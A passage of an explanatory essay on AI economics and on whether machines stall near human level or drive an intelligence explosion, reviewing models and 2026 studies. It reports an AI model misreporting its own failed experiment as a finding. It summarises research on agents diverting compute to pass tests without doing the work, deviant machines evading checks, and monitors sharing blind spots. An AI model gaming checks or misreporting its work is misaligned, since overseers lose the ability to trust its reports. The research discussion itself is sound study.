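But the owners would still have to pay this sum every year, and the recipients would have little to offer in return. The sum also overstates what people could buy, because output could grow twenty-seven-fold without any increase in land. A household with a tiny share of an enormous total income could buy plenty of manufactured goods and still be outbid for a field by a data centre's owner. For things that machines cannot make more of, people's share of total income matters more than the amount they receive.

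Who owns the capital at the start therefore matters. If people held shares in the machines, they would not need a government's permission each year to receive an income. Courts and police would still have to protect the shares, but large owners would want that protection too, so small owners might benefit from it. Small owners would still be in danger from a law that took away only small holdings, or from a company that issued new shares to its insiders.

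Better advice could help people notice such moves. Drago and Laine want everyone to have an AI system aligned to its user, and not to a company or a government. Such an adviser could read every bill and contract, warn its user about a change in pension law, and help thousands of people with the same complaint act together. It would do less to make up for lost bargaining power. A union with superb lawyers still cannot win a strike if the employer does not need its members, and a rich opponent can afford more advisers. AI advisers would be most useful early on, while people can still use their votes to secure a share of the capital.

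### Would competition remove machines that work against their owners?

The arguments so far hold even if machines do exactly what their owners ask. In practice, some machines would use resources for other ends. A firm that owned such machines should make less money, so competition might get rid of these machines. Two economic models test whether it would.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines use electricity to make consumer goods and more machines. Each machine wears out after one round of production, and the supply of electricity is fixed. People decide how much electricity a machine gets, but its software determines how its output is divided. A machine of type *h* first makes *h* copies of itself, including its software, and the rest of its output is consumer goods. The efficient type has *h* = 1, because it replaces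 itself exactly and leaves the most for people. Now suppose copying errors produce a few machines with a slightly higher *h*.

If buyers can see each machine's type, the market can contain the error. Machines with *h* above 1 sell for nothing, so firms do not give them enough electricity to multiply. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, every machine gets the same electricity, and those that make more copies take over. The only stable outcome is then that machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

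The surprising result is that very good but imperfect information does not help. Ely and Szentes assume that buyers see how many copies a machine made, with an error of at most *a* in either direction. A normal machine makes one copy, so any reading up to 1 + *a* looks innocent. Even if the market scrapped all the copies made by a machine with a higher reading, a deviant machine would on average leave at least

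h × G(1 + a − h)

surviving copies, where G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x.

Suppose that errors can be as large as 0.1 and become steadily rarer towards that limit. A machine that makes 5% too many copies is detected one time in eight, so it leaves 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92 copies on average and its line dies out. A machine that makes 1% too many is detected only one time in 200, so it leaves 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 copies on average. After a thousand generations, its line would be about 140 times as large. Small deviations can therefore spread through the market and upset the efficient outcome, even though large ones die out.

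This result depends on Ely and Szentes's assumption that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero as the error approaches its maximum size. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1% too many copies would be detectable one time in twenty. A market that scrapped all suspicious copies would then reduce the number of that machine's descendants by about 4% a generation, and the proof would fail.

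The final state is also odd because electricity is free in it. Its owners earn nothing by supplying it, so they would have every reason to switch the machines off. The model is better support for the claim that small deviations can spread unnoticed than for the claim that people would let them spread until there was nothing left to eat.

No one in the model can rewrite the software either. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to a related argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, compares AI development to breeding domestic animals because people choose which systems to copy. They can choose obedient ones, so even fierce competition need not favour selfish machines. But the paper accepts that superintelligent machines could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision. Ely and Szentes's machines fall between these cases because they copy themselves but people control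 their power supply.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, holds the machines' aims fixed and looks at what prices do to their behaviour. A firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity A. The agent diverts an amount *b* to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the work, and uses the rest productively. It chooses *b* to maximise

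m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here Π is the firm's profit, and f(b) is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task, which grows more and more slowly as *b* increases. The factor *m* is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep, given the risk of an economy-wide loss. With a 10% chance of losing half of everything, *m* would be 0.95. The owner knows the agent's aims but cannot dictate how it uses the capacity. The loss becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity.

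Diversion partly limits itself in this model. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer employees, because workers and AI make each other more productive. Wages fall, so each remaining unit of useful AI work earns more profit, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. But more diversion raises the risk of the common loss, which lowers *m* and makes useful work less attractive, while the reward from the unauthorised task stays the same. If agents expect a high risk, they divert more and so create the risk they expected. The same economy can therefore have two equilibria, with lower profits and consumption in the one with more diversion.

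Wages have this helpful effect only if AI needs human workers. In Restrepo's fully automated economy, total output is the sum of what people and computers produce, so a drop in the useful work machines do would not make the remaining useful work more profitable. This check on diversion would probably disappear when machines could do every job, unless some other price took its place. Pinter's version with two industries has such a price. If AI agents neglect software, for example, it becomes scarcer and its price rises, which makes it more rewarding to produce.

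Pinter also finds that private owners can install too much AI, because each ignores the risk that its own agents add for everyone. In the basic model, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would leave people better off, but in a two-industry example, people gain from an expansion in one industry instead. More checking by every firm does not necessarily help, because it raises wages, which weakens the reward for useful work. Moving money from AI capacity to checking can help. Pinter asked leading AI models to suggest realistic numbers, and their central answers implied a single equilibrium with little diversion. This is weak evidence about the real economy, and Pinter treats it as exploratory.

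### Who checks the work

In both models, much depends on how well people can check what machines are doing. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that this checking becomes the scarcest input in an economy full of AI agents. The cost of getting a machine to do a task falls with the price of compute, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. Suppose an auditor can check 20 reports a day and a firm's agents write 100. If the agents become ten times cheaper and the firm runs ten times as many, the auditor goes from checking one report in five to one in fifty. This can happen without the agents becoming more capable, so holding machine ability at human level would not prevent it.

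Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, made things that a person could judge in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks cost more to check. A firm that skips the checks saves money, while others bear part of the harm if something goes wrong. The result can be what they call a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output is high but less and less of it is what anyone wanted.

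The supply of competent checkers would shrink at the same time. People become experts by doing routine work when they are young, and machines take that work first. Senior staff also write down what they know, and companies use those records to train the systems that replace them. Catalini and colleagues conclude that the present arrangement, in which machines do the work and people approve it, is unstable. In their view, keeping AI aligned takes continual maintenance, which has to increase as agents do more.

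Machines could check other machines, since checking is a job too. But Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers can have the same blind spots as the systems they check, in which case their approval gives false confidence. Separately built checkers that failed in different ways would reduce this problem, though people would still need a way to know that the failures were different. Catalini and colleagues think society can avoid the hollow outcome by making firms liable for the harm their agents cause, training experts through simulated practice and treating checking tools as a public good.

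### Control that people give away

People might also hand over control because they expect machines to use it better. Leading AI executives argued about this publicly in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show that machines drive more safely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

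Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the Axios report the day it appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposed letting AI govern society but saw a strong case in many instances for letting it complete a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. A follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), quoted Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products.

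The report about Anthropic's staff rests on unnamed sources, and every executive in the dispute has a commercial reason to sound reassuring. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that Amodei's own writing and other Anthropic leaders' more explicit statements contradict the denial. Some evidence suggests that the attitude extends beyond one company. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told a Harvard audience that the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He explained that people in the industry agree because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who took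 the same view with resignation. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that most AI companies know a handover is unwelcome but have no better plan, and that the only acceptable alternative is not to build superintelligence.

This dispute is mostly about superintelligence, but the comparison with self-driving cars also applies to human-level machines. People would have good reason to let a machine make almost any single decision, because it would decide better than a person.

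Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is therefore hard to maintain. A finance minister might let AI systems forecast revenue, draft the budget and answer objections to it. Each is only a task, but a minister who hands over all three may have little left to decide. The minister could take the budget back only if someone in the ministry still knew how to write one. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a world in which nobody understands finance or politics any more, even though nobody has formally replaced the government.

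## Is there any reason for machines to stop near human ability?

The economic models and the arguments about control all started by assuming that machines stay at human level. The best-known reason to doubt this is that machines could take over AI research. A simpler reason is that whatever method produced a human-level machine can probably produce a better one, even if people still do all the research.

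### Extending the method

Chalmers (2010) sets this argument out in steps in *The Singularity*. If people build a machine as intelligent as an average human, they will do so by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent machines. Soon afterwards they will be able to extend the method, and the result will be a machine more intelligent than any human. Most of this follows from the definition, so the argument depends on whether the method is extendible.

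Some methods of creating intelligence can't be extended to surpass human ability. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but Chalmers points out that getting better at reproduction would not make the children geniuses. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron has a similar limitation, since a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is more promising because developers can improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer. They have been extending it for years, and it has produced today's most capable systems.

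However, Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, so a human-level stage could last thirty years without contradicting the argument. Extending the method might also become very expensive. If every improvement took ten times as much compute as the one before, developers would eventually run out of money or electricity.

Chalmers considers two reasons why machines might stop near human level, that people are about as intelligent as anything can be and that no easy path leads from minds like ours to better ones, and finds neither very plausible. Some limits on human brains have nothing to do with thinking. *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, gives the example of the birth canal, which could not widen much without making it harder to walk upright, and so held back the evolution of larger brains. But AI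 developers who want ten times as much computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many chips.

### Speed, memory and copies

Machines would have some advantages even if they reasoned no better than people. MIRI points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that computers can have far more working memory and storage than a brain. Machines can also be copied, an advantage the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence* (2014). Training a human surgeon takes many years and produces one surgeon, but a developer who had trained one good machine surgeon could run as many copies as there were computers to run them.

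The ten-million figure exaggerates the difference in speed of thought, because a computer needs a huge number of switching operations to produce a single word. MIRI also notes, more relevantly, that current systems already write prose and code orders of magnitude faster than people. A machine that reasoned exactly like a competent engineer but fifty times as fast would finish a year's work in about a week, and a hundred copies of it could try a hundred designs at once.

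Chalmers does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. That seems right for a problem that an engineer could never solve, since running a machine with the same ability faster, or running more copies of it, would not help. But companies and armies mostly have problems that competent people can solve, given enough time. Even if machines never thought better than humans, many fast machines working together could do far more than any human organisation.

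### Why people might set the limit

If machines stopped improving near human level, it would be a strange coincidence unless something about people caused it. Today's systems might stop there because they learn largely from what people have written, and because people judge much of what they produce.

A language model learns to predict human text. A model that did this perfectly would write just as people do, mistakes included, and more training of the same kind would not improve it. On this view, machines improve quickly until they match the people whose text they learn from, and then level off.

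However, a student can surpass teachers who make different mistakes. Suppose eleven doctors each answer a question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 92% of the time, so a student who learned only to repeat the majority's answer would beat every doctor. The student would still learn any error that most of the doctors shared. Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. The author of a crossword starts with the answers and makes up the clues, but a model that sees only the clues has to solve them to predict the answers. And a model that merely equalled the best human author on every subject would have a wider range of expertise than any person, including tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese poetry.

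Machines can also learn without human examples. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and according to MIRI it was far better than any human player after three days. Within about a year, Go programs in general went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest, with little sign of a plateau at the professional level.

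In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding doubts that we can infer much about other abilities from such successes. Trial and error works well in a game because the program finds out whether it has won, but Vinding is sceptical that it can bring machines much closer to doing everything people do with their minds and hands. The days of practice also came after decades of progress in hardware and years of work on the algorithm.

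A game can have a ceiling, beyond which better play hardly improves results. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, played a hundred games of chess against the program Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. This was not a crushing victory, since Stockfish was a year-old version running on less than ideal hardware. Perhaps two very strong chess players will mostly draw, even if one of them keeps improving. But both programs were much better than the best humans, so if chess has a ceiling, it is above human level.

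A narrower worry remains, which is that machines will pass people at tasks where success is easy to check but level off at other tasks. Historians could try to train a machine to write a better history of the Ottoman Empire than any of them could, by comparing its drafts and rewarding the ones they preferred. Eventually, though, they might be unable to tell which of two drafts was better, and would reward the more flattering one. Still, people can often recognise good work that they could not do themselves. Most diners cannot cook like a great chef but can tell when one chef is better than another. Human judgement would therefore tend to set a limit somewhat above human performance, by an amount that depends on the task.

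### What machines could do by late 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of machines surpassing people. In 2026, AI systems solved famous problems that mathematicians had been trying to solve for decades. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September, had helped to solve long-open problems and scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. According to Todd, AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that month.

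These results refute the simplest version of the argument about human data, because nobody had written down the solutions for the machines to copy. But mathematics has an unusually good check on success. A proof is either valid or not, and software can verify one written in a formal language. The results are therefore consistent with the sceptical view that machines will level off only where success is hard to check.

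A good check does not guarantee quick success either. In the video game Slay the Spire, it is clear whether the player has won. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the leading models could hardly beat the game at first, but within six months they won more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won only 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

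In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on work that is harder to check, giving them 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would have, and one attempt without human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work. This was a failing result, because someone would have had to reject or revise the models' work on every task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set their output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures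 as a key finding about what those models could do.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November, and again none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general capability. Two Claude models did match an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also rated their own output above better human work, which makes it harder to replace human graders with machines.

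The finding that no model passed any task is weaker evidence of a limit than it sounds. Before the October results, Epoch removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. A test that drops tasks once machines can do them will always show machines below human level. The tasks were also few and came from a single employer. The best average score rose from 65% to 82% in under a month, which doesn't look like a plateau, though one new model is not enough to establish a trend.

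*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the MIT FutureTech group, provides better evidence about the trend. The researchers took more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations and wrote up to two concrete examples of each. Five language models from a pool of 41 attempted each example, and people with experience of the job gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the work as it was, 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 that it was better.

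Across all the models, 60% of answers were acceptable, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. With 7 as the passing score, the leading models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only around 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues therefore compare progress to a rising tide, which lifts performance on short and long tasks together, rather than a wave that suddenly makes one group of jobs automatable.

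In the study, newer models gave a higher share of superior answers than older ones, as well as a higher share of acceptable ones. If learning from people held machines near human level, the share of superior answers might be expected to stall while the share of acceptable ones kept rising. The result rules out only a ceiling close to the average worker, because the highest rating on the scale is "better than average". A slightly better report gets the same rating as one that no human could have written.

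Mertens and colleagues estimate that if the trend continued, models would do 88–97% of these tasks acceptably by 2030, depending on task length, and 78–91% better than an average worker. They regard this as a fast scenario, since growth in compute or advances in algorithms could slow. The remaining failures would take a long time to disappear, because the failure rate has been halving every two to three years. Starting from 30% in late 2025 and halving every two and a half years, it would be 7.5% in late 2030 and would reach 1% in about 2038.

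The sample favours machines. It leaves out purely physical work, and GPT-4 had already selected the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. This led to the odd result that models did best in installation, maintenance and repair, where 69% of answers were acceptable, and worst in law, at just under 50%. The models were doing only the parts of a repairer's job that involve text.

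Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as picking up a dropped screw. Schaal scored 19,000 tasks on features that should make them easier or harder to automate, such as how much data exists and how much of the skill is tacit. Management and science came out as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. These rankings are predictions from a theory, not measurements of what machines can do.

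Success rates also fall when the test is a whole project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how AI models performed on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compared the models' work with that of a paid professional. In July 2026, the best model matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best model when the test was first released. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a perfect score would not show that machines could take over a whole profession, because the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained.

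### Why machines may never be "human-level" across the board

This evidence makes it hard to say what level machines are at. They have solved problems that defeated the best mathematicians, yet they cannot do a junior researcher's job at Epoch. Their ability is also uneven within computer work. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but was behind Fable 5.1 on its software index. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

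Unevenness matters a lot if HLMI requires machines to match people at every task. The table shows an invented example in which machines gain ten points a year in each of three skills. A score of 100 means as good as a competent human worker.

| Year | Proving theorems | Writing reports | Wiring a house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| 3 | 130 | 100 | 50 |
| 8 | 180 | 150 | 100 |

HLMI arrives in year 8, when machines can finally wire a house. By then they are far better than people at the other two skills. The three scores are never all close to 100 in the same year, so the world reaches HLMI without ever having machines that are roughly human at all three skills. MIRI likewise expects weak AI systems to have a strange mix of skills above and below human level, and strong ones to be well outside the human range.

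This argument assumes that the leading skills keep improving while the others catch up. If every skill stopped at 100, theorem proving would stay at that level for eight years until wiring caught up, and machines would settle at human level. The argument from unevenness therefore still needs a separate case against a ceiling. Machines have already passed 100 in mathematics, but their report writing might still stop there if human judgement limits it.

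The gaps between skills could also be small. Chalmers argues that this depends on how closely different abilities are linked. If one general ability lay behind most skills, improving it could raise them all within a year or two, and machines might then briefly be roughly human at nearly everything. The links seem looser so far, since models that can solve famous mathematical problems still misread their own failed experiments. People are also already close to perfect at some tasks. A machine can read a clearly printed address faster and more cheaply than a careful person, but not much more accurately.

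Machines might also never master every human skill. If robots remained too clumsy or too expensive to wire houses, machines would never reach HLMI. Progress could stall with machines far better than people at mathematics but worse at plumbing. The stability of such a world would depend on where machines surpassed people. Machines that were superhuman at designing weapons or winning arguments could threaten people's control even if they never learned manual trades, whereas machines that were superhuman only at Go would not.

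## Could machines that do AI research drive themselves far past human level?

People could take machines past human level by extending methods that already work, but progress might be much faster if machines did the research themselves. I. J. Good argued this in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design an even better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

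Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because he left out diminishing returns, the tendency of each improvement to be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, the next gain is 2.5%, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good expected, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues make the same objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), and add that a shortage of some other input could also hold the research back.

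Diminishing returns are common in research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to keep progress at the same rate. AI developers have also used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from their training data, which they can do only once. But unlike better crops, better AI can help with the research that improves it. So the outcome depends on whether AI adds research labour faster than the research gets harder.

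### A model of the feedback

Economists usually describe this race with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. The term dA/dt is how fast A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

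The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling it makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate work or wait for one another. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed group of researchers adds the same amount to A every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

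Once machines do all the research, the amount of labour depends on the software:

L = C · A

C is the compute available for running automated researchers. Modellers usually hold it fixed, to find out whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. If it could, the result would be a software-driven intelligence explosion. Substituting C · A for L and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

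The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling effort more than doubles the number of automated researchers the chips can run. They can then complete the next doubling of effort in less time, so progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

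Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is about 0.79 times if r is 1.5 and 1.35 times if r is 0.7.

| Doubling of A | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.8 months | 6 months | 8.1 months |
| Third | 3.8 months | 6 months | 10.9 months |
| Tenth | 3 weeks | 6 months | 7 years |
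| Twentieth | 2 days | 6 months | 141 years |

In the first column, the times for the doublings never add up to more than 29 months, however many there are, so according to the equation, A would be infinite after 29 months. On a graph, the curve would climb towards a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote, without crossing it.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines this kind of model, is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Modellers expect the equation to stop fitting reality before then. Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. In the two unequal cases in the table, Ord's r would be 1.33 and 0.57 instead of 1.5 and 0.7. The two versions are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1.

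The model also assumes that researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, so Ord suggests that "labour explosion" would be a better name. This may make it an underestimate, because machines could also work on making their successors cleverer. But the machines must already be good researchers, since infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would discover very little. At HLMI, they would be good enough by definition.

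### What the evidence says about r

The most cited estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), two researchers associated with Epoch AI, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared the growth in software efficiency with the number of published papers, their proxy for research effort, separately for computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error.

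Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for computer vision (0.7 to 2.1) and reinforcement learning (0.4 to 2.7) both include values well below 1.

Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, used these numbers to estimate how progress would speed up after full automation. They averaged the three subfields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assumed that the first doubling would take four and a half months. Each later doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before, and within about a year and a half progress would be ten times faster than it is today.

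That calculation assumes that nothing else slows progress. Its λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Most modellers assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would still take only about 23 months, instead of 17.

The data are a bigger problem. Counting papers in one subfield misses ideas from others. Language models, for example, rely on "residual connections", which drew heavily on computer vision. Research effort outside the leading companies probably grew more slowly than inside them, so Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count would raise some of their estimates. Chan and colleagues point out that developers were also using far more compute every year during the same period. Some of the progress credited to researchers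 may therefore have come from compute, which would be a reason to lower the estimates.

### Two kinds of progress

Treating research labour as a single number also implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

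Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks, so each gets less.

Efficiency returns are the growth rate of AI efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Recent estimates imply that the compute AI needs for the same performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while research staff at leading companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Taking logarithms gives 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07. This is just above 1, so efficiency is improving only just fast enough for AI research to keep speeding itself up.

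For capability, Tadepalli used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds in half its attempts. Since 2023 this length has doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to compute. Given how METR's tasks vary in length, each doubling would let AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. From these figures, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45.

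Both figures are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and 49% of them produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, so that finding is more robust.

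### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether acceleration could already sustain itself without more staff or training compute. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Judging from past data, raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. They assume that this gain takes about 15% more research effort, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

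Progress therefore accelerates if a model that scores one point higher makes research more than 15% more productive, because that gain more than offsets the added difficulty of the next point. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition it would have had to make the company's research more than 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues started from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By the time Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, its models were about 16 points better. That is about 9% per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain. If it was twofold, the figure is 4.4% per point.

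However, 9% is an average, and recent points may well be worth more than early ones. If productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first eight points and to four times that level over the next eight, the later points would be worth 13% each. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the figure to increase, so a result below the threshold in September 2026 is weak evidence that the figure will stay below it.

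r could be well above 1 while the feedback is still too weak, because the studies cover different stages of automation. Ho and Whitfill's r applies once machines do all the research, when doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the workforce. Cunningham and colleagues describe a period when people still did much of the work and better AI added less to it. Tadepalli's model covers the transition and assumes people always do some share of the research, however small. The studies also measure effort differently, by counting papers, staff, or staff and compute together.

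Changing these inputs can reverse the conclusions. Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold assumes that the return to research is 1. If the return were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the 9% would exceed it.

A test of one company can also miss feedback between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes how an improvement in AI can help research at other companies as well as at the one that made it. Suppose each improvement at one company leads to another 0.8 times as large at the same company, and one 0.3 times as large at its only rival. Either company's gains would fade if it were alone. But if both improve at once, each gets 0.8 from its own work and 0.3 from its rival's, a total of 1.1, so the gains grow.

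### Compute for experiments

The estimates of r above 1 depend heavily on the extent to which research needs compute. Researchers test ideas by training models, so if the number of researchers increases a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as many chips as before.

Ho and Whitfill address this problem in a technical appendix, where they estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Under a common formula for combining inputs, doubling the researchers without adding compute increases research effort by only 26%. This cuts their estimates of r to a third, from 1.2–1.9 to roughly 0.4–0.6, all too low for an explosion. Citing only the original range as evidence for an explosion leaves out this adjustment.

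In other formulas, extra researchers eventually stop helping. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought discusses one in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Under this formula, an unlimited number of AI researchers, however capable, would make software progress only about 30 times faster. The limit depends on ρ, which measures how well labour can replace compute. The more negative ρ is, the harder it is to replace compute with labour. If labour and compute have equal weight, the limit is 2^(−1/ρ). That is 32 when ρ is −0.2, the value behind Davidson's figure, but 1,024 when ρ is −0.1 and only 4 when ρ is −0.5.

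Nobody knows how well labour can replace compute in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but two versions of their model gave conflicting answers.

The answer depends heavily on how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can test an idea on a tiny model, more efficient software lets them run many more tests on the same chips. If the test needs a model close to the largest current one, better software doesn't allow many more tests, because the largest model also needs more computation as the software improves. Chan and colleagues conclude that in this case, the limited data suggest software alone could not cause an explosion. Small experiments can mislead, since some ideas work only at large scale, but researchers can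 already predict some large-scale results from very small models. Automated researchers might also design better experiments and waste fewer of them.

Developers could also buy more chips. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for compute, which makes AI more capable. But chip factories and data centres take years to build, so the extra revenue would do little to relieve a shortage of compute that appeared within months.

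### Data and the tasks that still need people

Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues report that from 2028 the supply of text on the internet will probably grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to produce useful training examples for machines that surpass them. In mathematics and programming, machines can instead learn from their own successful attempts, much as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

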